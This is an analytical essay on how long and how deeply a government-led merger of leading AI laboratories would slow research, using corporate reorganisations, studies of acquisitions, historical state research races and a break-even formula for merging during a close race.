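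Leadership disputes affect research more directly. Each laboratory arrives with its own model design and plan for the next large training run, and someone has to choose between them. Until then, small experiments can continue, but a run that would occupy most of the chips for months can't start.

Requiring security clearances changes little at first if researchers keep their access while officials investigate them. If they lose access until they are cleared, their projects stop, and so do some projects of colleagues who depend on them. *AI 2027* assumes that clearances take two months, but a government investigating thousands of people, many of them foreign citizens, could easily take longer.

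Staff departures are the hardest part of a reorganisation to plan for, because the government can't choose who leaves. Some knowledge, such as why an earlier training run failed, is only in employees' heads, and new managers may not notice it's gone until the same problem comes back.

### What happened when AI companies reorganised

Google announced on 20 April 2023 that it was merging its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. The same day, it named Demis Hassabis, who had run DeepMind, as head of the new unit. Google released its first Gemini models that December, less than eight months later.

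Those eight months don't measure how long the merger took. Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, told staff that the leaders had already been coordinating for months. According to The Decoder's *With Google Deepmind, Pichai is going all in*, the two groups were reportedly working on Gemini together by March. Google had also owned DeepMind since 2014, so the merger raised no question of compensation or legal authority.

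The reorganisation continued long after the first release. In April 2024 Google moved more of its model-building teams into Google DeepMind. According to Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the original merger had helped speed up Gemini and had unified the company's machine-learning infrastructure. The team behind the Gemini app followed in October, and in *The AI opportunity* Pichai (2024) expected this to make later-stage training more efficient. Google spent 18 months bringing these teams together and kept releasing models throughout. If the reorganisation delayed Google's work at all, it seems to have slowed it slightly over a long period rather than stopped it. Pichai had an obvious interest in calling the merger a success, but his account is consistent with this timeline.

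Meta's reorganisation was more disruptive. Its Llama 4 model disappointed many users in April 2025. That June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a data company, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to Outlook Business' *Project Avocado & Mango*, the unit had models working internally by January 2026, after about six months, but Meta's chief technology officer said they still needed a "tremendous amount" of further training.

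The unit released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes nine months spent rebuilding the company's AI software from the ground up. The model was competitive but did not lead. Kahn (2026) reported in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that it scored 89.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced scientific reasoning, against 92.7 to 94.3 per cent for the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

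Meta kept reorganising while it built the model. In March 2026 it created another AI engineering group, which drew in developers for data collection that some found mind-numbing. Weiss (2026) reports in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* that staff felt "whiplashed" by the changes. But the pace then picked up, with an update to Muse Spark in July and a much larger model, Muse Wonder, on 12 October. KSL's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* quotes Meta as saying that it had gone from rebuilding its foundations to the frontier in fourteen months. Wang told Griffin (2026), in *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*, that the new models were competitive with the best available.

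Meta's nine-month rebuild is the best available guide to how long it takes to replace a laboratory's software, though Meta had plenty of money and a single owner. Meta replaced its old system because the results were poor. A national project that merged laboratories might not need a rebuild, because it could keep the leading laboratory's system and move the others onto it.

The main AI merger of 2026, between SpaceX and xAI, involved less reorganisation of research. Elon Musk controlled both companies, xAI became a subsidiary, and SpaceX had no comparable laboratory to combine with it. Two members of xAI's founding team still resigned within days of the deal in February: Tony Wu, who led work on reasoning, and Jimmy Ba, who led AI safety. By then half of the founding team had left, according to Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI's Founding Team* (2026). The merger can't explain all of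 the departures, because one founder had left in January due to illness. A former employee also complained about working 12-hour days, including on weekends and holidays.

A laboratory can lose several senior people and still finish a large training run within four months of a merger, at least when its chips and software stay where they are. Musk said in March that Grok, xAI's model, had to be rebuilt from its foundations. On 25 May he announced that a new base model had finished training and would be public in two to three weeks, in a post reproduced in PCWPlus' *Névleg is összeolvadt a SpaceX és az xAi*. The company took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*).

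In all three cases, the time from the merger to the next model is weak evidence of how much delay the merger caused. A new model takes many months to build even without a merger, and nobody knows when these models would otherwise have appeared. A laboratory can also finish a model it had already started, and the disruption would then affect the following model. Release dates also depend on how ambitious the model is. Meta deliberately made Muse Spark small to test its methods before building anything larger.

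Some losses appear only after a reorganised company releases its first models. Andrew Tulloch, an AI researcher at Meta, put off leaving until the company had launched its new models and its Muse assistant (Albergotti, 2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*), so judging the reorganisation by those models would miss his departure. It is also hard to separate the effect of the new structure from the effect of money, because companies tend to reorganise when they are in trouble and to spend heavily at the same time. Meta, for example, offered some researchers pay packages reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

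### What acquisitions do to scientists' output

Studies of acquisitions have much larger samples and can compare scientists whose employer was acquired with similar scientists elsewhere. Most of these studies measure output by patents.

Paruchuri, Nerkar and Hambrick (2006), in *Acquisition Integration and Productivity Losses in the Technical Core*, used patent applications to study 3,933 inventors at acquired pharmaceutical firms. Integrating a firm into its buyer generally made its inventors less productive. Productivity fell most among those who lost the most social status and centrality in the combined company. A merger of five AI laboratories would put many people in that position, since only one of the five heads of pre-training could keep the job.

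Verginer and Riccaboni (2025), in *The impact of biotech acquisitions on inventor productivity*, measured the loss by following 15,318 inventors through 1,375 acquisitions of biotechnology firms between 1990 and 2010. Because firms that attract buyers may be unusual, the study compared inventors at acquired firms with inventors at firms that had not yet been acquired but later would be. Its method, staggered difference-in-differences, compares how the two groups' output changed around each acquisition.

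Acquisitions raised the share of inventors who left by 13.5 percentage points. Verginer and Riccaboni report a 13.6 per cent fall in patents and a 35 per cent fall in patents weighted by citations from later patents. These are logarithmic estimates, equivalent to actual falls of about 13 and 30 per cent. The losses became statistically significant within two years and showed no clear recovery after five. Inventors who stayed did worse than those who left, especially if they had done nearly all their earlier work for the acquired firm.

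*Acquisitions, inventors' turnover, and innovation* (Ornaghi and Cassi, 2026) found a similar pattern in pharmaceutical companies, using European patent records from 1978 to 2015 to trace inventors' careers. After an acquisition, the share of inventors who stopped patenting rose by 7.6 to 17.5 percentage points, and the share who moved to another employer rose by 12.2 to 18.9 points. The most productive inventors were also more likely to leave, so the buyers were not simply cutting their weakest staff. Those who moved produced about 30 per cent fewer patents than similar inventors whose firms had not been acquired.

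Among inventors who stayed, those who worked with colleagues from the buying company lost very little, and almost all of the decline came from those who didn't work with them. A merged AI project might therefore need to mix its teams early. But managers may have picked the most promising people for joint work, in which case mixing everyone would help less than the figures imply.

Part of the fall in patents reflects budget cuts, which a government in a race would presumably avoid. Ornaghi and Cassi cite an earlier study of 27 large drug mergers in which patents fell by 10 to 20 per cent over three years while research spending fell by 5 to 10 per cent. In another study, of 65 mergers, patents fell by 30 per cent and spending by about 20 per cent. Patents per unit of spending therefore fell by roughly 8 per cent in the first study, using the middle of each range, and 12 per cent in the second.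 The adjustment is crude because drug companies' research budgets include clinical trials, which produce few patents.

Mergers of similar organisations seem to go better. Kapoor and Lim (2007), in *The impact of acquisitions on the productivity of inventors at semiconductor firms*, found that inventors from acquired firms became less productive than those at firms that stayed independent, and that their productivity converged with that of the buyer's own inventors. Inventors from acquired firms were more productive when the two firms had similar routines and when the acquired firm was relatively large. Leading AI laboratories are large and work in similar ways, so they may combine more easily than a large drug company and a small biotechnology firm.

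Unlike scientists at merging drug companies, who can join a competitor if they dislike the merger, researchers at a merged national project would have no other leading laboratory in the country to join. That might keep them in their jobs, or push them abroad or out of the field.

These studies mostly follow people at the acquired company, but the delay from reorganising depends mainly on the company that takes over. Suppose five laboratories have equal research staffs, and the leader absorbs the other four. If each of the four loses 15 per cent of its researchers and the rest become 15 per cent less productive, each one's output falls by 28 per cent. The merged project still has 3.9 times the research effort of the leader alone, instead of five times. Such losses reduce the speed-up from pooling, but the project becomes slower than the leader was before only if the merger disrupts the leading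 laboratory itself, for instance by locking out its staff or diverting its best engineers to help the newcomers.

### Why the leading laboratory has most to lose

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopoly has less reason than a competitive industry to pay for a better technology, because it sells fewer units and so saves less in total. *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions* (Holmes, Levine and Schmitz, 2012) gives a different reason. Firms often have to cut output for a while when they bring in a new technology, which the paper calls a switchover disruption, and they lose the profit on the sales they miss. A monopoly makes more profit on each sale, so it loses more during the change.

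Suppose two firms each sell 100 units a month. One has little competition and makes $10 profit on each unit, while the other makes $2. A new machine would save each firm $1 a unit, or $100 a month, but installing it stops production for a month. The first firm would lose $1,000, which would take ten months of savings to recover. The second would lose $200 and recover it in two months. If a better machine will replace this one in six months, only the second firm would gain by installing it.

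The same reasoning suggests that a laboratory doing well has more to lose from a merger than one doing badly. Meta could rebuild everything in 2025 partly because few people wanted the model it already had. The leading laboratory in a race would give up its fastest months of research and the sales that help pay for its chips, so its managers would probably resist a merger the most. A government could overrule them, since it does not bear the lost sales directly, but it would still lose the research. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much work remains and how close the rival is.

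### What government reorganisations show

The Department of Homeland Security, which began work in 2003 by combining 22 agencies, is the best-documented large merger in recent American government. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the merger on its high-risk list that year and still had it there in 2007. GAO's 2007 report *Department of Homeland Security* estimated that successful transformations of large organisations take at least five to seven years, even when they are easier than this one.

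Leadership turnover made the merger harder. The Department of Homeland Security had two secretaries and three deputy secretaries in its first two years, according to Government Executive (2005). Ten years after the merger began, it still had overlapping programmes and weak management systems, although it had carried out more than 60 per cent of GAO's 1,800 recommendations, according to Government Executive's *Homeland Security Faulted for Program Fragmentation* (2013).

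The estimate of five to seven years is for how long a merged organisation takes to work properly as one body. The Department of Homeland Security kept guarding borders and screening air passengers throughout, so the estimate is a better guide to when a merged AI project would reach full speed than to how slow it would be until then. It is probably too long even for that, because Homeland Security brought together far more people than work at the leading AI laboratories, and its agencies did very different jobs, from customs to disaster relief.

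A more recent reorganisation, in Britain, involved AI directly. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, created in 2023, was responsible for AI policy and for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. In 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department and divided its work. The institute moved to the Office of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, alongside a new AI taskforce, according to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’: Burnham slammed over plans to dismantle tech department*.

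Technology trade groups had warned that the break-up would slow the institute's work, and one member of the House of Lords said that "12 months is an eternity in AI". Ministers replied that the new structure would be more agile. Both claims were predictions, whereas Heloise Dunlop, of the think tank the Institute for Government, drew on earlier experience. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop notes that reorganising departments can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once new computer systems, pay rises and lost productivity are included. The department had also struggled to fill senior posts after taking over responsibility for digital government, and it had only just got through that reorganisation when Burnham broke it up.

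Governments also reverse each other's changes. Britain moved its central digital teams from the Cabinet Office to the technology department in 2024, and two years later the Government Digital Service was moving again. If an AI project takes several years to settle, a new president could want to reorganise it before the benefits of the first reorganisation have outweighed the disruption.

Moving a policy body is much simpler than moving a laboratory. The AI Security Institute tests models that other organisations build, and most of its staff can keep doing the same work under a different minister. A laboratory has to keep huge computing clusters running, protect its model files from theft and avoid interrupting training runs that last for months. The British case is therefore useful evidence about distraction, recruitment and political reversals, but not about how long the technical part of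 an AI merger would take.

### A plausible range for the delay

A merger would plausibly slow research by 10 to 50 per cent for six to 18 months, compared with the pace the leading laboratory would have kept on its own. Where the slowdown falls within those ranges depends heavily on how the government carries out the merger.

| How the merger happens | Length | Depth | Progress lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
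| The leading laboratory keeps its managers, staff and code, and gradually takes over the others' chips | 6 months | 10% | About 0.6 months |
| The government combines the teams but keeps the old systems running until new ones are ready | 12 months | 25% | 3 months |
| Companies fight the merger, staff lose access while they wait for clearances, and many leave | 18 months | 50% | 9 months |

Two companies' reorganisations give these lengths of delay some support. Google took 18 months to bring its teams together, and Meta took nine months to rebuild its software and 14 to produce a model it considered among the best. But each company was reorganising itself by choice, and neither had to bring in competitors' staff or satisfy a security agency.

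The depths rest on weaker evidence. The 10 and 25 per cent figures are in line with the acquisition studies, but those studies counted patents, mostly in drug and biotechnology companies and mostly at the firm that was taken over. Applying their results to a leading AI laboratory is a matter of judgement. The 50 per cent figure is a guess about a badly run merger. A project would lose that much if a third of its researchers had left or were waiting for clearances and the rest got a quarter less done.

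The delay from a merger could also fall outside the range. A government that locked everyone out until they had clearances could stop research completely for months. But if AI systems were already doing most of the research and programming, losing staff would matter less and engineers could convert the code faster, so the delay might be only a few weeks.

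## Past races in which states consolidated research

Governments have often consolidated research to beat a rival, but none has done it by merging profitable companies that already led the world. The closest parallels are four projects that consolidated research to different degrees and a fifth that deliberately kept competing developers separate.

| Case | Perceived rival | What came together | Time the change took | Result |
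| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US atomic bomb | Nazi Germany | University research, under the Army | 3 months to find an effective director, almost 11 to transfer everything | Successful test in July 1945 |
| Human genome | Celera, a US company | Public sequencing, in a few large centres | About 10 months | Draft in June 2000, 18 months before the 1998 target |
| Moon landing | Soviet Union | Government space research and rocket teams, in NASA | 21 months | Landing in July 1969 |
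| British computers | IBM and other US firms | Private computer makers, in ICL | 7 years to a common product range | Fujitsu bought control in 1990 |
| COVID-19 vaccines | The virus, more than any country | Funding, supplies and planning, but not the developers | No merger | First US authorisation within 7 months |

Five cases are too few to estimate the average effect of consolidation, especially as they are all famous and historians pay less attention to projects that fail quietly. Governments also tend to spend far more money when they consolidate, so it is hard to tell whether the money or the consolidation made a project faster. Nobody knows how long any of these projects would have taken under a different structure.

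### The atomic bomb

American leaders thought Germany might be ahead of them. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. In May 1942 James Conant, the chemist who advised the government on the bomb, estimated that the Germans could be as much as a year ahead. "Three months' delay might be fatal," he wrote in a report quoted in Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb*. His evidence was thin: Germany had seized a ton of heavy water, German scientists had reportedly been working on the problem in 1940, and intercepted messages showed German agents were interested in atomic weapons. That December Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, told President Roosevelt that Germany was quite possibly ahead.

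The US government had no large private effort to disrupt when it took over research on the atomic bomb. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010) reports that academic scientists did most of the American work in university laboratories in 1939 and 1940, and that private foundations provided most of the money. The first federal money, in February 1940, was $6,000. The Department of Energy's *Office of Scientific Research and Development* reports that Bush's two research organisations spent about $15 million on the bomb and the Army then spent $2.2 billion. More than 99 per cent of the spending came after the Army took over, and most of it paid for new factories.

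The consolidation happened in stages. In October 1941 Roosevelt told Bush to move as fast as possible but not to go beyond research and development. Bush took direct charge of the work in December, after the United States entered the war, and divided it among three scientists. One of them, Arthur Compton, gathered nuclear reactor research in Chicago during the first half of 1942. In June the government made the Army responsible for building the plants.

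The Manhattan Project went badly in the summer of 1942. Colonel James Marshall, its first Army director, knew nothing about nuclear physics and put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately. Nobody had the authority to settle disagreements between the scientists and the Army, according to the Department of Energy's *Groves and the MED*. On 17 September the Army put Leslie Groves, the engineer who had built the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project. Within two days he had acted to obtain the site and won a higher priority for materials. By May 1943, Vannevar Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development had handed the Army almost all its remaining work on the bomb.

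The transfer therefore delayed construction by up to three months, as long as Conant had feared. It harmed research much less. Ernest Lawrence's group in Berkeley kept improving its method of separating uranium, and on 2 December Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Some of the delay might have happened anyway, because nobody yet knew which kind of plant would work.

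Once Groves was in charge, the project kept close to its schedule. In December 1942 Bush predicted that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945, and the first test took place on 16 July 1945. Groves saved time by skipping pilot plants and settling factory designs before the research behind them was finished. As a result, the factories often broke down during trial runs.

It is hard to say how much of this speed came from having a single project. The government gave the project nearly unlimited money and priority for scarce materials. American scientists also had a British report from July 1941 that concluded about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb.

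The single project still pursued several designs. In May 1942 Conant could not tell which of four ways of making bomb material would work, so he recommended pursuing all of them. He also worried that scientists would complain in public if he dropped their method. In November the project cancelled one of the four, the centrifuge, because its parts kept failing under vibration. Nelson later recommended a similar approach, starting with several designs and dropping some as evidence came in. Centrifuges eventually became the standard way to enrich uranium, though perhaps engineers could not have made them work during the war.

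Germany's effort was smaller and more scattered. According to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, the War Office and the Post Office paid for separate uranium research, and the directors of the institutes involved largely set their own agendas. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes Horst Korsching, one of ten German scientists the Allies interned after the war, as saying that cooperation on the American scale would have been impossible in Germany because "each one said that the other was unimportant".

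Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) argue in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that Germany never started a bomb programme, which would mean that it did not lose a race for the bomb by failing to centralise its research. German nuclear research cost an estimated 10 million marks, while the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. They estimate that a mark of spending burdened the German economy about as much as a dollar burdened the American one, so the American effort was roughly 200 times as large relative to the economy. They add that no German scientist worked out in any detail how a bomb would function.

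The historian Mark Walker disagrees about how hard the Germans tried. He considers the German and American projects comparable until the summer of 1942, when the United States began investing in huge factories and the war made research in Germany increasingly difficult. But in both accounts, Germany never built an industry to make bombs. Merging its research groups would not have created that industry.

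The United States kept racing long after Germany had stopped being a threat. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. Groves did not accept this as final, and later explained that, without positive knowledge to the contrary, the Americans had to assume Germany's best scientists had the full support of their government and industry. In November 1944, Allied investigators in Strasbourg found strong evidence that Germany had not got beyond research. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the American test. By then the project had too much momentum to stop, and the United States was still at war with Japan.

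German journals had offered public clues during the war. Popp and colleagues count about 500 papers in them on nuclear physics and cosmic rays, which suggests that the country's leading physicists had time for other work. The physicist Rudolf Peierls read many of these papers in Britain and was reassured. But they could have been a deception, so military planners could not safely rely on them.

### The human genome

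The Human Genome Project was an international effort to sequence all human DNA, funded by governments and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. According to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*, Craig Venter announced in May 1998 that his new company, which became Celera, would finish within three years, four years before the public project. By that October, the public project had completed only about 6 per cent of the sequence.

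The funders responded by concentrating the work, but they did not merge the institutions doing it. In March 1999 the US government gave $81.6 million to three American centres to begin sequencing at full scale. Twenty institutions in six countries took part in the project, but the Sanger Centre in Britain sequenced 30 per cent of the genome, according to yourgenome's *The Human Genome Project*.

The project's leaders brought their deadlines forward twice. In autumn 1998 they promised a working draft by the end of 2001 and a complete sequence by the end of 2003, two years earlier than planned. The following March they moved the deadline for the draft to spring 2000 (Russo, *Genome Project Moves Up Deadline for 'Working Draft'*). They announced the draft on 26 June 2000, the same day Celera announced its own.

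Part of this acceleration came from setting an easier goal. The draft covered about 90 per cent of the genome and still had gaps and ambiguities, whereas the complete version was supposed to have no gaps and be 99.99 per cent accurate, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute. The project declared the sequence complete in April 2003, about two years ahead of the original date, which is a better measure of the time saved than the draft's completion date.

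Better technology also helped. *The Bermuda Triangle* explains that new sequencing machines could run around the clock. Pilot studies had begun in 1996, and their success led to an expansion in 1998, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Human Genome Project Information Archive*. The project's leaders attributed the earlier date to efficient work in the pilot phase, while some other researchers attributed it to the race with Celera, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Human Genome Project ahead of schedule*.

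Competition probably made a difference. The Human Genome Project asked for more money and gave priority to a draft after Celera's announcement, and a technical improvement alone would not explain that change of plan. *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome* also credits Celera with prompting a large increase in resources. If so, this case is poor support for a national AI merger, because the pressure came from a domestic competitor, and such a merger would remove domestic competition.

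Celera also benefited from its rival's work. It produced its own data in nine months but combined them with the public project's data to assemble the genome, according to *The sequence of the human genome* (2001). The public project had a policy of publishing its data, which a state trying to keep a lead in AI would be unlikely to do.

### The race to the Moon

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. The US government responded by creating NASA, which opened a year later and absorbed an existing aeronautics agency with about 8,000 staff. NASA took over the Army's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that December. The Army refused at first to give up Wernher von Braun's rocket team, which did not move to NASA until July 1960. The Air Force kept its own space projects throughout.

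Work continued during those 21 months. NASA started Mercury, its first programme to put people in space, within days of opening, and von Braun's team went on developing the large Saturn rocket. The United States still lost the race to put a person in space when Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April 1961. Alan Shepard made a short flight on 5 May. The reorganisation probably did not cause this three-week gap, because NASA could have launched Shepard in March but chose to test the rocket once more first.

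The Americans then chose a goal that would take longer to reach. Von Braun advised the White House in April 1961 that the United States had an excellent chance of landing people on the Moon first, because the Soviet Union would need a rocket about ten times as powerful as any it had. The Soviet lead mattered less because so much work remained. President Kennedy announced the goal in May, and NASA achieved it in July 1969.

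NASA directed the programme, but private companies built most of the hardware. Boeing, North American Aviation, Douglas and Grumman each made major parts of the Saturn V rocket or the spacecraft, and remained separate firms that could compete for later contracts. The merger covered teams the government already controlled, so it caused none of the ownership disputes that merging AI companies would.

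The Soviet state owned every design bureau, but the bureaus competed for money and political favour. Sergei Korolev and Vladimir Chelomei promoted rival Moon projects. Valentin Glushko, the leading designer of rocket engines, quarrelled with Korolev over fuels and would not make the engines he wanted for his Moon rocket, the N1. Korolev turned to a bureau that specialised in aircraft engines. In August 1964 the leadership approved both projects, assigning Chelomei the flight around the Moon and Korolev the landing. The N1 failed in all four of its test launches between 1969 and 1972.

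State ownership did not guarantee a unified effort in the Soviet Moon programme, where design bureaus competed with each other. Similarly, China's government could probably order AI companies to merge but might find it harder to make their leaders cooperate. Rivalry between bureaus was only one reason the Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon, though. The Soviet leadership approved its landing programme three years after Kennedy announced his and spent less on it, and the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, died in January 1966. The same system of bureaus had also produced Sputnik and Gagarin's flight.

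### Britain's computer industry

The creation of International Computers Limited (ICL) in 1968 is the closest of the five cases to a merger of AI companies, because it combined working private firms with competing products. Britain's Labour government wanted a company that could compete with IBM and other large American manufacturers. Under government pressure, International Computers and Tabulators (ICT) took over the rest of the British industry, according to the Computer History Museum's *International Computers and Tabulators, Ltd. (ICT)*. The state held only 10.5 per cent of the new company, and former ICT shareholders held 53.5 per cent, according to the Science Museum Group's *International Computers Limited*. ICL was therefore a state-backed private company, a weaker form of state involvement than centralisation.

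ICL inherited two incompatible ranges of large computers, English Electric's IBM-compatible System 4 and ICT's 1900 series, which worked differently from IBM's machines. English Electric had full order books, while ICT, with twice as many employees, was struggling. ICL almost phased out the 1900 series, but political pressure saved it, according to BCS's *ICL a British flagship*.

ICL then had to support both computer ranges while it designed a third to replace them. *A Brief History of ICL* dates the launch of the new range, the 2900 series, to 1975, seven years after the merger. IBM had announced its own common range, System/360, in 1964.

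The government protected ICL at first. The company won 97.6 per cent of the government's computer orders in its first year, according to Information Age's *ACS Heritage Project*. The Conservative government elected in 1970 opened those orders to competition, but in the recession of 1971 it had to lend ICL £40 million, which ICL spent on its 2900 series of computers. A merged AI project could face a similar change of policy if it took longer than one government's term to produce results.

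Nobody can say whether the merger that created ICL slowed British computing overall. The separate firms might have failed sooner, since IBM had far more money and a much larger home market. ICL was successful for a time, but the British telecommunications company STC bought it in 1984, and Fujitsu bought 80 per cent of it in 1990.

Seven years is probably too long an estimate for AI. ICL's customers owned machines and programs that they expected to keep using, so the company could not simply drop one of its ranges. Most users of AI models can switch to another model with much less work, so a merged project could retire its weaker models quickly. Politicians might still protect a weaker laboratory to save jobs or please a region, as they protected the 1900 series.

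### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, which the US government announced on 15 May 2020, accelerated the development of COVID-19 vaccines without merging the companies that made them. The race was mainly against the virus. Russia and China were also developing vaccines, but an American vaccine would have been just as useful if one of theirs had come first.

The government backed six vaccines, two from each of three technologies. It paid for factories to start production before trials had shown that the vaccines worked, and used the Defense Production Act to get developers the supplies they needed. This removed much of the companies' financial risk and let them run stages in parallel that they would normally run one after another. Each company kept its own scientists, methods and management.

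Regulators authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech on 11 December, less than seven months after the announcement, and Moderna's a week later. Backing several developers proved useful. Sanofi and GSK had to delay their vaccine after weak results in older people, Novavax did not get US authorisation until July 2022, and AstraZeneca never got it. A merged project that had chosen only one of those three vaccines would have finished much later.

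Operation Warp Speed deserves only part of the credit for how quickly COVID-19 vaccines were developed. Researchers had worked on messenger RNA and related coronaviruses for years, and Moderna began its first human trial in March 2020, before the programme started. High infection rates also helped the trials produce results quickly. Pfizer's vaccine, the first to finish, relied less on the programme than most of the others did. Pfizer took no government money for development, although it had a $1.95 billion government order for its first 100 million doses.

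Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, proposed a similar programme in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). The government would set goals and tests, fund a few ambitious projects, coordinate compute and protect the laboratories from spies, and the companies would stay separate. Laye was certain that within a year this would produce an AI researcher able to compress ten years of progress into one, but gave no evidence for this timetable.

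The vaccine programme is a better guide to finance than to research speed. It worked partly because companies would not otherwise have risked so much money on unproven products. Leading AI companies already risk far more, so government guarantees would add less. The government could still help with things they struggle to get, such as electricity and protection from foreign intelligence services.

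### How far the Manhattan Project resembles AI

American officials and advisers compare AI to the Manhattan Project more often than to the other four cases. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy and that the US government needs space and time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI. Nuclear history has no parallel, for example, to releasing a powerful model to the public. Gibbons still finds the analogy useful as a warning against giving single individuals enormous power.

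The Manhattan Project and a state-led merger of AI companies differ most in who owned the work before the state stepped in. The Manhattan Project belonged to the state from the start, whereas an opinion piece in the South China Morning Post described the government as having become a "tenant" of private companies in AI. The Army's $2.2 billion would be roughly $40 billion in today's money, and the largest cloud and internet companies were expected to invest about 19 times that in 2026 alone. In 1942 only the state was able and willing to pay for the factories, so its arrival greatly sped up the work. An AI merger would bring little new money and would interrupt companies that are already building at full speed.

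A race to build a bomb also has a clearer finish than a race to build AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, while the strategic value of AI is continuous. A three-month delay in 1942 mattered only if it changed who got the bomb first or when the war ended. A country whose AI research slows for three months has weaker models during that time for uses such as cyber defence or scientific work, even if it later recovers its lead. A merged AI project might also have no equivalent of the July 1945 test to show that it had won.

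The Manhattan Project and NASA both had years of work left when the government reorganised them. The troubled summer of 1942 took up three of the 37 months between Roosevelt's approval of the Army's role and the first test, or about 8 per cent. NASA's 21 months of transfers took up about 16 per cent of the time between its opening and the Moon landing. Neither case shows what happens when a government reorganises its leading laboratories with less than a year to go.

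## Whether a close race makes the delay too costly

The Manhattan Project and NASA had years in which to recover the time they lost to reorganisation. A government in a close AI race might not, which suggests an argument against centralising:

- Reorganising the laboratories slows their work at first.
- In a close race, a temporary slowdown can lose the race.
- The speed-up that follows may come too late to make up for it.
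- So a state in a close race should not centralise.

The argument holds when little work remains, but not in every close race, because a state with years of work ahead can lose a few months, make them up and still finish sooner. It also doesn't account for a state that is already behind and will probably lose if it does nothing.

Reorganising almost certainly slows work at first, but the loss could plausibly range from less than three weeks of progress in a gentle merger to nine months in a hostile one. Whether the loss matters depends on how much time is left to recover it.

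### How much work has to remain

Let *W* be the work remaining before the finish, measured in months at the leading laboratory's present speed. The merged project works at a fraction *r* of that speed during the *d* months of reorganisation, and at *m* times that speed afterwards.

By the end of the reorganisation, the project has done *r* × *d* months of work. The rest takes (*W* − *rd*)/*m* months, so the project finishes after

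*d* + (*W* − *rd*)/*m* months.

The laboratory alone would have taken *W* months. The merger therefore saves time only if

*W* > *d*(*m* − *r*)/(*m* − 1).

The right-hand side is the break-even point. Suppose the reorganisation takes six months at half speed and the merged project then works 1.5 times as fast. The break-even point is then 6 × (1.5 − 0.5)/(1.5 − 1), or 12 months.

| Work remaining | Finish without a merger | Finish with a merger | Effect |
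| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | Month 3 | Month 6 | 3 months lost |
| 6 months | Month 6 | Month 8 | 2 months lost |
| 12 months | Month 12 | Month 12 | None |
| 24 months | Month 24 | Month 20 | 4 months saved |
| 36 months | Month 36 | Month 28 | 8 months saved |

Other assumptions give very different answers. This table applies the formula to the three kinds of reorganisation for which the earlier evidence suggested rough lengths and depths.

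| Reorganisation | Break-even if *m* = 1.25 | *m* = 1.5 | *m* = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months at 90% speed | 8.4 months | 7.2 months | 6.6 months |
| 12 months at 75% speed | 24 months | 18 months | 15 months |
| 18 months at 50% speed | 54 months | 36 months | 27 months |

How well the government manages the merger matters more here than how much compute it pools. With a speed-up of 1.5, a hostile merger needs five times as much remaining work as a gentle one to break even. Raising the speed-up from 1.25 to 2 at most halves the break-even point. However large the speed-up, the break-even point is longer than the reorganisation itself, so a state that expects to finish in five months can't gain from a merger that takes six.

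The formula also treats the laboratory's own speed as constant. If growing compute doubles that speed every year, the break-even point in the main example falls slightly, from 12 months to about 10.4, because the slow months come early, when a month of work achieves less. But growing compute also limits the head start from pooling to about seven months in this example, so a state further behind than that could not win by merging, however much work remained.

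### Adding a rival

Suppose a rival keeps working at its present speed and doesn't merge its own companies in response. If the home state has a lead of *g* months, the rival finishes after *W* + *g* months. The merged project finishes first if

*W* > [*d*(*m* − *r*) − *gm*]/(*m* − 1).

A negative *g* means that the home state is behind. With the same figures as before (six months at half speed, then 1.5 times the old speed), the results are:

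| Position before the merger | Result without a merger | Work that must remain for the merged project to win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months ahead | Win | More than 3 months |
| 1 month ahead | Win | More than 9 months |
| Level | Tie | More than 12 months |
| 3 months behind | Loss | More than 21 months |

The formula applies only if the reorganisation ends before the project finishes, which here requires at least three months of remaining work. With less than that, the project finishes while still working at half speed. A state that is one month ahead with two weeks of work left would win despite the merger, because it would finish before losing its whole lead. It would lose if it had between one and nine months of work left.

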